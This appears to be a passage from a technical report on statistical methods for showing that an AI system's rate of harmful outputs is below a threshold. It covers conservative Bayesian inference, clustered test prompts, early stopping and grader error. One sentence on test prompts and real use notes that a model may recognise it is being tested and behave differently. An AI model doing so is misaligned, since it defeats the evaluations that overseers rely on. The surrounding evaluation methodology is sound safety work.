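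If a change makes harm ten times as common as it was in the earlier versions, the appropriate prior is roughly Beta(1, 249), and the exceedance probability after a clean record is 29%, not 3%. The clean record is only weak evidence against such a change, because it has a 71% chance under the old prior and a 20% chance under the new one.

The developer can include this doubt in the prior. If there is a 20% chance that the change had this effect, a clean record reduces that chance to 6.5%, and the overall exceedance probability is 4.7%. The developer has to base the 20% on knowledge of the change, since the records of the earlier versions contain no information about it.

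### A harm rate of exactly zero

As noted earlier, a prior that puts a 50% weight on a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly cuts the exceedance probability after 1,000 clean tests from 0.367 to 0.0004. For any weight w on zero, the exceedance probability is

(1 − w) · (0.999¹⁰⁰¹/1001) / [w + (1 − w)/1001]

The drop is so large because the uniform part of the prior makes a clean record very unlikely. If the prior from the ten earlier versions replaces the uniform part, a clean record has a 71% chance even when the harm rate isn't zero. A 50% weight on zero then lowers the exceedance probability only from 3.0% to 1.3%. A single harmful event rules out a rate of zero, so the weight on zero no longer has any effect, however large it was. If the rest of the prior is uniform, the exceedance probability jumps from 0.04% to 73.5% after that event.

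The idea is useful in software engineering. Zhao and colleagues point out that operators of a nuclear shutdown system need it to work every time during its life. To be 99% confident of no failure in 100 uses, they need a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per use, and for 10,000 uses, about 1 in a million. If there is a 99% probability that the software has no faults, they can be at least 99% confident that it won't fail over any number of uses. Such a claim is plausible for software simple enough for its designers to get completely right.

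A large prior weight on a harm rate of zero is much less plausible for a language model, which produces text by random sampling and gives a small probability to a vast range of outputs. That weight needs a reason from outside the model, such as the absence of any tool that could cause the harm.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Every prior so far has been a complete curve, with much of its shape chosen for mathematical convenience. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) avoids that. Researchers first developed it for safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems, where assessors expected to see no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to records that contain some failures.

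The assessor states only two beliefs:

- The harm rate is at or below an engineering goal ε with probability θ.
- The harm rate cannot be below some floor, for instance because hardware sometimes breaks.

Developers aim for ε, which is stricter than the threshold t. The test has to show that the rate is at most t. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these two beliefs, and CBI finds the one that gives the highest exceedance probability.

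Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a single rate u, at or below the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a single rate v, at or just above the threshold. Write L(p) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for the likelihood of k events in n tests. Then

P(p > t) ≤ (1 − θ)·L(v) / [θ·L(u) + (1 − θ)·L(v)]

The proof divides the possible rates into those up to the goal, those between the goal and the threshold, and those above the threshold. Within each range, a single well-chosen point can replace the prior's curve without changing the posterior probability of exceeding the threshold. Prior probability between the goal and the threshold supports the claim that the system is safe enough, so moving all of it above the threshold raises that posterior probability. Finally, the proof places u, the point in the lowest range, where the data are least likely, and v, the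 point above the threshold, where they are most likely.

With no harmful events, a higher rate always makes the data less likely. The point u therefore sits at the goal itself, and v sits just above the threshold, where a bad system is hardest to detect. Take a 90% belief that the harm rate is at most 0.01%, a threshold of 0.1%, and 1,000 clean tests:

- L(u) = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905
- L(v) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368
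- P(p > t) ≤ (0.1 × 0.368) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.043

The exceedance probability is at most about 4%, whatever else the assessor believes. It was at most 10% before the test, so most of the reassurance came from the prior belief. The table shows how much the bound depends on θ.

| Prior belief that p ≤ 0.01% | Highest exceedance probability after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring it to 5% |
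|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 5,710 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 3,270 |
| 90% | 0.043 | 830 |
| 99% | 0.004 | none |

The uniform prior requires 2,994 clean tests. CBI requires fewer if the prior belief θ is above about 56%, and more if θ is lower. If θ is 99%, the system passes without any tests.

If testing produces a harmful event, the point u moves to whichever end of its range makes that event less likely, which is the floor in the running example. With a floor of one in a million, one event in 1,000 tests raises the highest exceedance probability from 4% to 98%. The increase is this large because the worst prior places the 90% belief on a nearly perfect system, and the event is strong evidence against such a system. To bring the probability down to 5%, the tester needs about 7,660 tests in total with no further events, compared with about 4,740 under the uniform prior. Without a floor, u would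 be zero and no amount of further testing would be enough.

### The self-driving figures

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question of how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made famous in 2016. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support that level of safety with 95% confidence.

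Zhao and colleagues supposed that the developers aimed for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% sure that they had succeeded would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure of human-level safety, while one who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. RAND's 95% is a confidence level and these are posterior probabilities, but regulators could use either as a rule for accepting a vehicle, and the comparison shows how much the prior belief changes the required mileage.

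Once deaths have occurred, the worst-case prior requires far more miles. Showing that autonomous cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 79 billion with CBI and the 90% belief. The paper defends the larger requirement as necessary to avoid optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior.

### Why testing cannot support a claim below the goal

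In the running example, 830 clean tests are enough to support a claim that the harm rate is below 0.1%. If the developer instead wants to claim a rate below 0.005%, half the engineering goal, no number of clean tests is enough under CBI.

The assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%, but this belief doesn't specify how far below 0.01% the rate might be. A prior that puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.01% is consistent with it. That prior gives no probability to rates below 0.005%, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no number of tests can raise that probability above zero. An assessor who could also justify, say, a 50% belief that the rate is below 0.001% would avoid this problem.

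Claims just above the goal are possible but expensive. When no harmful events occur, the number of tests needed to bring the exceedance probability down to 5% is approximately

ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (t − ε)

The number of clean tests required grows without limit as the threshold approaches the goal. For a threshold of 0.011%, a 90% prior belief that the rate meets the goal of 0.01% requires about 75,000 clean tests, compared with only about 27,000 for the uniform prior. When the threshold is near the goal, a strong prior belief of this form doesn't help, because the worst-case prior contains two rates that testing can hardly tell apart.

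### Where the prior belief comes from

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the study, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing θ on similar systems that passed similar verification, using the share that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They would lower this figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. They see the best prospects in cars with a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

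In the running example, the prior fitted to the ten earlier versions gives only a 22% probability that the harm rate is at most 0.01%. With θ at 22%, the highest exceedance probability after 1,000 clean tests is 0.59. A developer with that history needs more evidence, such as a new safeguard with a good record elsewhere, before claiming a θ of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the worst for every question, and that an analyst who reuses one for a different question will get an overly optimistic answer. Suppose an analyst starts with the 90% belief, sees 100 clean tests, and wants to find the highest possible average harm rate. The prior that was worst for exceeding 0.1% gives an average of 0.018%. The worst prior for the average puts the remaining 10% at a rate near 1% and gives 0.049%.

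### Carrying evidence over to a changed system

Developers often test one version and release the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the belief that, with probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100%, the old version's clean miles count fully for the new one, so after 69 million of them the new version needs no test miles. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million.

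The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify discarding the old evidence and starting again, because the 69 million miles depended on a 90% belief that the old version had met its goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

More evidence about the old version can make the new one look worse. Suppose an assessor of the AI system is 90% confident that the old version meets the 0.01% goal and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. With no tests, the worst-case probability that the new version exceeds 0.1% is 20%. After 3,000 tests of the old version without harm, it is 15%, but after 10,000 it is 25%, and after 100,000 it is above 99%. A system with a harm rate of 0.01% would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 tests without harm.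 Under the worst-case prior, such a long clean record therefore makes it likely that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a related model to vehicles that move to a new environment. With 200 clean test scenarios in the new environment, the worst-case confidence rose from 0.844 to 0.899 as the number of clean scenarios in the old environment grew from 0 to 1,000. It levelled off there because the stated prior beliefs limit how much old evidence can contribute.

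A staged release can avoid some of these limits. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests before certification may amount to only about 1,000 flights, far too few to support a claim about the tens of millions that follow. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in a small fleet over six months, and that fleet's flights then provide evidence for a larger fleet over the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since used CBI to work out such release schedules for self-driving cars.

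### A question nobody asked?

No assessor believes that a harm rate is either exactly 0.01% or just above 0.1%, with nothing in between. One can therefore object that a worst-case prior gives the wrong probability for a release decision. The person deciding wants to know how likely the system is to exceed its threshold, but CBI calculates how likely this would be for someone who held that implausible belief.

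A worst-case prior can require much more testing than a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free uses an assessor needs to see before the probability of 46 further uses without failure reaches 99%. The uniform prior requires 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to 1 in 1,000,000, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free uses.

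The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability over rates between 0.01% and 100%, and a short test rules out most of that range. The worst-case prior puts the same 99.99% on a rate of about 0.024%, which takes tens of thousands of uses to rule out. If the assessor had set the upper dividing line above about 0.022% instead of at 0.01%, no amount of testing could have reached the 99% target after a single failure.

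Salako and Muhammad accept that worst-case priors don't represent what an assessor believes. The assessor's stated beliefs do that, and the worst-case prior shows what those beliefs don't rule out. They argue that if the result seems too pessimistic, the evidence was too weak to exclude the unfavorable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result is still useful because it shows developers which evidence is missing.

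The reply is convincing when the bound is low enough. If the limit for release is an exceedance probability of 5%, a bound of 4.3% shows that the system meets it to everyone who accepts the 90% belief, even if they disagree about the rest of the prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends this kind of argument to tests that may be dependent. The reply is weaker when the bound is high. The bound of 0.59 for the developer with ten earlier versions is no evidence that the system is bad, since the same stated belief is also compatible with an exceedance probability of zero. Using that figure to choose between two systems or to make a forecast would run into the problem that Winkler and his coauthors described.

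Stating more beliefs narrows the gap, provided that the evidence supports them. The record of the ten earlier versions supports a 92% probability of a rate up to 0.1%, as well as the 22% probability of a rate up to 0.01%. Adding this second belief lowers the highest exceedance probability after 1,000 clean tests from 0.59 to 0.062. That is about twice the 0.030 given by the complete fitted prior, but it doesn't require anyone to defend the exact shape of a beta curve.

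## Dependent tests, early stopping and unrepresentative samples

### Repeated prompts

The exceedance probability of 0.37 after a clean record assumes that the 1,000 tests were independent. But a tester might write 100 prompts and collect ten responses to each. If a prompt tends to bring out harm, several of its ten responses may be harmful, and if it doesn't, ten clean responses provide little more information than a few would.

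Statisticians measure this dependence by the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if every response to a prompt has the same outcome. With m responses to each prompt, the correlation multiplies the variance of the observed harm rate by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry about as much information. With ten responses per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 526. Under the uniform prior, this raises the exceedance probability after a clean record from 0.37 to 0.59. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 100 and the probability would be 0.90.

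A correlation of 0.1 is not especially high. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an allowance for clustering. For MGSM, which presents 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, allowing for clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran each of 15 tasks five times, reports that intervals allowing for clustering were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals calculated over separate attempts, which implies a ρ of about 0.3. All of these tests measured success at tasks, which is far more common than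 the harms considered here, so their correlations are only a rough guide.

If every response is harmless, there is no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the tester has to get it from other data, such as results for an earlier version that failed more often or for a milder form of the same behavior.

Dependence is even stronger when a human expert attacks the system and adapts each message to the last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts a hundred such messages as one test. A second test starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

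### The beta-binomial model

Using the effective sample size of 526 in an exact formula is only a rule of thumb. The design effect describes how much clustering inflates the variance of the observed rate, but when no events are observed, the calculation needs the probability of seeing none, which the variance doesn't determine. The Clopper–Pearson interval also requires a whole number of independent tests, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction.

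The *beta-binomial* model represents the clustering directly. Each prompt has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate p. (Here the beta distribution describes differences between prompts, not anyone's beliefs about p.) Its parameters are

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p at 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, this is Beta(0.009, 8.991). Most prompts then almost never lead to harm, and a few do so often. The chance that all m responses to one prompt are harmless is

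[b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before it, because every clean response makes it more likely that the prompt is safe. The next clean response is therefore less informative. In this example, the second response to a prompt counts for 0.9 of an independent test and the tenth for 0.5. The ten together are worth about 7 independent tests, so 100 prompts are worth about 700 rather than 526. The exceedance probability is 0.50 under a uniform prior for p, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.43%. With 526 independent tests, these figures would be 0.59 and 0.57%.

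The rule of thumb is too pessimistic here even if the harm rates of the prompts don't follow a beta distribution. For an average rate of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.1, the chance of a clean record is between 0.40 and 0.52, whatever the shape of the distribution. The chance is lowest if one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and the others share a rate of 0.09%, and highest if about 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the others never produce harm.

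A tester who can choose should use new prompts rather than repeat old ones. With 1,000 clean responses, the exceedance probability is 0.37 if they come from 1,000 different prompts, 0.50 if they come from 100 and 0.80 if they come from ten.

### One prompt, a fixed set or all prompts

Whether clustering matters depends on which rate the tester wants to estimate. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three targets: the rate on a single prompt, the average rate on a fixed set of prompts, and the average over the whole population of prompts the set came from. The table shows what a tester can infer about all three from 100 prompts with ten clean responses each. Its last column gives the upper end of the exceedance bracket, which is the chance of a clean record if the rate is exactly 0.1%.

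| Target | One-sided 95% upper limit | Upper end of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| One of the prompts | 26% | 0.99 |
| The fixed set of 100 prompts | 0.30% | 0.37 |
| All prompts, if ρ = 0.1 | 0.43% | 0.50 |
| All prompts, if ρ is unknown | 3.0% | 0.90 |

For the fixed set, the ordinary calculation holds without correction because the prompts are not drawn at random and the model produces each response independently. Differences between the prompts make a clean record less likely at a given average rate, so the usual limit is conservative. For all prompts, a tester who knows nothing about ρ can count each prompt as a single test, which gives the last row.

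*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions like them. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the simplest standard error, calculated from the spread of results across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

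Keller and colleagues favor generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each tested model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but need more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In the NIST data, the tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions, but their answers were more consistent when the same table question was repeated. Repeating a table question would therefore add less information than repeating a logic question.

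Zhang and colleagues show how much the target can affect a conclusion. They calculated 36 intervals for the difference between two automated graders' measurements of how much a language model had improved, each from about 32 prompts. When they treated the prompts as fixed and resampled only the repeated runs, 13 of the intervals excluded zero. Five excluded zero when they resampled only the prompts, and none did when they resampled both.

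They also use the Hoeffding bound, which relies only on the smallest and largest possible values of a result. Unlike the Wald and bootstrap intervals, it therefore still has some width when every test is clean. But for 1,000 clean tests its one-sided 95% limit is 3.9%, thirteen times the exact limit, so it isn't much use for rare harms.

### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an example of a report that mixes prompts and responses. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the card covered 328 test prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one test, the exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that led to a more harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%.

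But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the share of responses that were harmful, and the card doesn't state the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts produced none, the rate would be between 0.24% and 1.22%. That range depends on a guess about how the graders treated prompts with mixed results. The card mentions that about half of the sampled responses were harmful in one of the four cases, which suggests that harm was clustered by prompt. Readers would need a count of harmful responses to calculate the rate and an estimate of ρ to judge its precision.

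### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose one tester plans to stop at the first harmful output, which appears on test 1,000. Another plans exactly 1,000 tests and also sees one harmful output. For both, the probability of the data depends on p through the same factor, p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior. Under the uniform prior, the exceedance probability is 0.735 in both cases.

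The confidence statements differ because they depend on which other results were possible. With a planned 1,000 tests, a result at least this favorable means no more than one failure, which has a probability of 0.736 at the threshold. A tester who continues until the first failure is certain to see one, so only the number of harmless tests before it is informative. A result at least this favorable then means at least 999 harmless tests before the failure, which has a probability of 0.368 at the threshold. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.47% for the planned 1,000 tests and 0.30% for testing until the first failure.

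However, stopping at the first failure makes the simplest estimate, one failure divided by the number of tests, too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages 0.69%, because an early failure produces a very high estimate.

Stopping when the result looks good is more dangerous. Suppose a system passes when the upper end of the bracket is 5% or less. That takes 2,995 tests with no events, about 4,740 with one, or about 6,300 with two. A tester who plans one of these lengths in advance has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the threshold. Extending the test to the next length after each event, up to about 10,500 tests with five events, raises that chance to 13%. A tester who kept extending without limit would eventually pass the system.

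The posterior from each of these records is still correct for someone who accepts the prior. But the main argument for the uniform prior was that it limits the chance of passing a bad system, and that limit holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance or fails the system at the first event.

### Retesting and late thresholds

When a test finds a harmful output, developers usually fix the cause and test again. Suppose one event occurs in 1,000 tests and a second set of 1,000 after the fix is clean. The exceedance probability then depends on what the fix did. Under the uniform prior, there are three plausible answers:

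- If the fix had no effect, the record is one event in 2,000 tests, which gives 0.41.
- If the fix changed the system so much that the old tests no longer apply, the record is none in 1,000, which gives 0.37.
- If the fix removed that one failure and changed nothing else, an analyst might count 2,000 clean tests, which gives 0.14.

The last figure is optimistic because the failure found in testing is also evidence that the system has others, and deleting every failure after its repair always leaves no recorded failures.

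A confidence limit for the repaired system can use only the tests run after the repair, provided they use new prompts. Running the old prompts again mostly checks whether the repair worked on those prompts. The error rate applies only to a single attempt. If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and the repairs do nothing, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

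Choosing the threshold after seeing the data doesn't invalidate the posterior's exceedance probabilities or the 95% upper limit, but it can guarantee that the system passes. For example, a tester with a clean record could report a 95% upper limit of 0.3% and then adopt 0.3% as the threshold. For this reason, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that developers publish the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before they test.

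### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants to check the results after every test and stop at any time can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each test, built so that in at least 95% of repeated samples every interval in the series contains the true rate. The latest interval is therefore valid whenever the tester stops. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary intervals for a fixed number of tests don't have this property.

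The simplest version checks a single threshold. The tester chooses an alternative rate in advance, say 0.01%, and starts with a score of 1. After each test, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of the result at the alternative rate divided by its probability at the threshold:

- for a harmless output, 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009
- for a harmful output, 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1

If the true rate is at or above the threshold, the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore declare the system below the threshold as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes about 3,330 clean tests, compared with 2,995 when the tester fixes the number in advance. Each harmful output adds about 2,560 more clean tests.

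A full confidence sequence makes this comparison for every possible harm rate and keeps the rates the data haven't ruled out. It replaces the single alternative with a weighted average of many, with weights the tester fixes beforehand. After 1,000 clean tests, equal weights on all rates from 0 to 1 give an upper limit of 0.99%, more than three times the ordinary limit of 0.30%. Weights from a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, which has a mean of about 0.1%, give 0.37%. Being able to stop at any time therefore raises the upper limit modestly if the tester has a good idea of the likely range of harm rates, and substantially otherwise.

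### When clean tests lower confidence

Tests can also depend on each other in ways that no one has measured. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. In their model, a failure can make failure on the next test more or less likely. The assessor states a belief that the system meets its engineering goal, and also how likely it is that the tests are positively correlated, so that failures tend to come in runs.

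The worst case combines a harm rate just above the threshold with perfect correlation, so that either every test fails or none does. Such a system almost always produces a clean record, however long the test. Take the earlier 90% belief that the harm rate is at most 0.01%, and add a 1% chance of positive correlation. The highest exceedance probability consistent with these beliefs first falls and then rises:

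| Clean tests | Highest exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 4,500 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% |
| 30,000 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 62% |

The figure rises because a good system with a harm rate of 0.01% should have failed several times in 50,000 tests. Its chance of completing them all without a failure is under 1% if the tests are independent, whereas a clean record is very likely if they are perfectly correlated.

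In an example from Salako and Zhao, the engineering goal is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the system completes 100,000 tests without failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor has even a 0.35% prior doubt about independence, that limit rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

No one expects a system to behave exactly like this worst case, but the model is useful because perfect correlation represents ordinary reasons why a test might never fail, such as prompts that happen to be easy or a fault in grading. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to rule out such reasons with other evidence before relying on a long clean record. They also find that a few failures can help, since a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty as clean results accumulate,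 although this may take a great many tests. Clean tests also can't eventually undermine confidence if the system might be completely free of faults, but that possibility is hard to justify for a language model.

### Test prompts and real use

Salako and Zhao require each kind of test case to appear as often in the test as it does in real operation. Many safety tests of language models don't meet this condition, and a larger sample doesn't correct the mismatch. Suppose a system never produces harm in English but does so in 4% of conversations in other languages, which make up 5% of its use. Its overall harm rate is 0.2%, twice the threshold, but a test conducted only in English will find no harm, however many conversations it includes.

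In general, a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the harm rate under another, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains. All of the harm could come from inputs that the test almost never samples but that users send constantly. To get a limit on the harm rate in real use, the tester needs an assumption that links the two distributions.

One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than, say, three times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most three times the rate on the test distribution. After 1,000 independent clean tests, the upper limit for real use is 0.9% instead of 0.3%, and under a uniform prior for the test rate the exceedance probability can be as high as 0.72. The assumption fails for prompts that the test leaves out. If those make up 0.1% of use, they alone could raise the harm rate to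 the threshold.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries on a score based on word use. On a score from a neural network, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so clean results on both would be little evidence about real use.

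These differences are in wording and don't show whether the harm rate in use is higher or lower. The real queries also represent ordinary use, and deliberate attacks may resemble the benchmarks much more closely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. A tester with access to a system's own logs can avoid much of the problem by drawing test prompts at random from recent use, at least until the users or their habits change. Even perfectly matched prompts are not enough if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

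## Grading errors and unreported incidents

So far the count k has meant the number of harmful events in a test. What a tester actually has is the number of outputs that a grader, often another language model, marked as harmful. Graders make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

- The *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags.
- The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. (Medical papers usually give the *specificity*, which is 1 − f.)

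When harm is rare, nearly all outputs are harmless, so even a small f can produce more false flags than true ones. A grader with f = 0.2% judges 99.8% of harmless outputs correctly, yet it produces about two flags per 1,000 tests of a system that never causes harm. Counting those two flags as harms gives an exceedance probability of 0.92 under the uniform prior. More tests make the error worse. After 10,000 tests, the harmless system has about 20 flags, and the probability rises to 0.998.

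OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.01%. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would give the same figure if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement matter a lot at such low rates and that it accepts some false positives to find more real cases, but the announcement gives no error rates for the detector.

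### Correcting the flag rate

The expected flag rate q combines the harmful outputs that the grader catches with the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when s equals f, because harmful and harmless outputs are then equally likely to be flagged, so the flags give no information about the harm rate.

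If 1,000 tests produce three flags, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.002, the corrected harm rate is 0.001/0.798, or 0.125%, instead of 0.3%. With two flags the estimate is zero, and with one it is −0.125%. A sample of 1,000 tests gives a negative estimate 41% of the time if the system is harmless, and 23% of the time if its harm rate is at the threshold of 0.1%.

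Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for an automated judge that looks for similar pairs of items in scientific reviews. The judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs in a labelled set, so the corrected estimate is zero for any flag rate below 3.2%. For a safety test, such a 0% would mean only that the grader raised too few flags to distinguish them from its mistakes.

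A posterior avoids negative values, because the prior excludes them. If s and f are known, the calculation for three flags runs:

- A uniform prior for p makes q uniform between f and s, so q cannot be below 0.002.
- A harm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a flag rate of 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0028.
- The exceedance probability is P(q > 0.0028)/P(q > 0.002), with both terms from Beta(4, 998).
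- The result is 0.692/0.857, or 0.81.

Without the correction, the figure would be 0.98. The table gives both versions for other counts.

| Flags in 1,000 tests | Exceedance at face value | Corrected for known s and f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

With no flags, the correction raises the exceedance probability because the grader may have missed some harm. The 1,000 tests are then equivalent to only 800 perfectly graded ones. The false-positive rate f drops out of the calculation because there were no false flags. Two flags, the average number for a harmless system, still leave a probability of 0.69 because 1,000 tests can hardly distinguish an expected count of 2.0 flags from one of 2.8.

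### When the error rates are only estimates

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the correction treats a test's accuracy as known, which it never is. Their paper is about COVID-19 antibody surveys, but the objection is stronger for rare harms.

Suppose the developer estimates f by running the grader on 500 outputs that people have labelled harmless. If the true f is 0.2%, the grader will flag about one of them, but the count varies by chance. The table shows how the exceedance probability for the test with three flags depends on this count. The last column uses a uniform prior for f as well as for p, with s still fixed at 0.8.

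| Flagged among 500 harmless outputs | Chance of this count | Estimate of f taken as exact | Uncertainty about f included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Including the uncertainty makes the answer less dependent on luck, but it still ranges from 0.70 to 0.88. Testing more outputs doesn't solve this, because if f could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%, even a flag rate known to be exactly 0.3% is consistent with any harm rate from zero to 0.25%.

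Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because it has to be measured on harmful outputs. At the threshold, 500 random outputs contain an average of 0.5 harmful ones. Testers therefore have to use examples from elsewhere, such as deliberate attacks, and assume that the grader catches ordinary harm equally well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether conversations with Claude disempower its users, oversampled conversations that its classifier had rated severe to give a person enough of them to label. The study reports only limited validation for its classifiers of actual disempowerment, which is rarer.

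### Research on language-model judges

Since late 2025, several groups have adapted the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test set and the labelled set. Its simulations used 1,000 test answers, 200 labelled answers and a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 true accuracies. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few accuracies.

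The corrected intervals covered the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is acceptable for a win rate near one-half but useless for a harm rate near 0.1%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address thresholds directly. They convert the limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate, as in the example above, and then subtract a margin for chance:

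margin = 1.645 · √[t′(1 − t′)/n + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/m₀]

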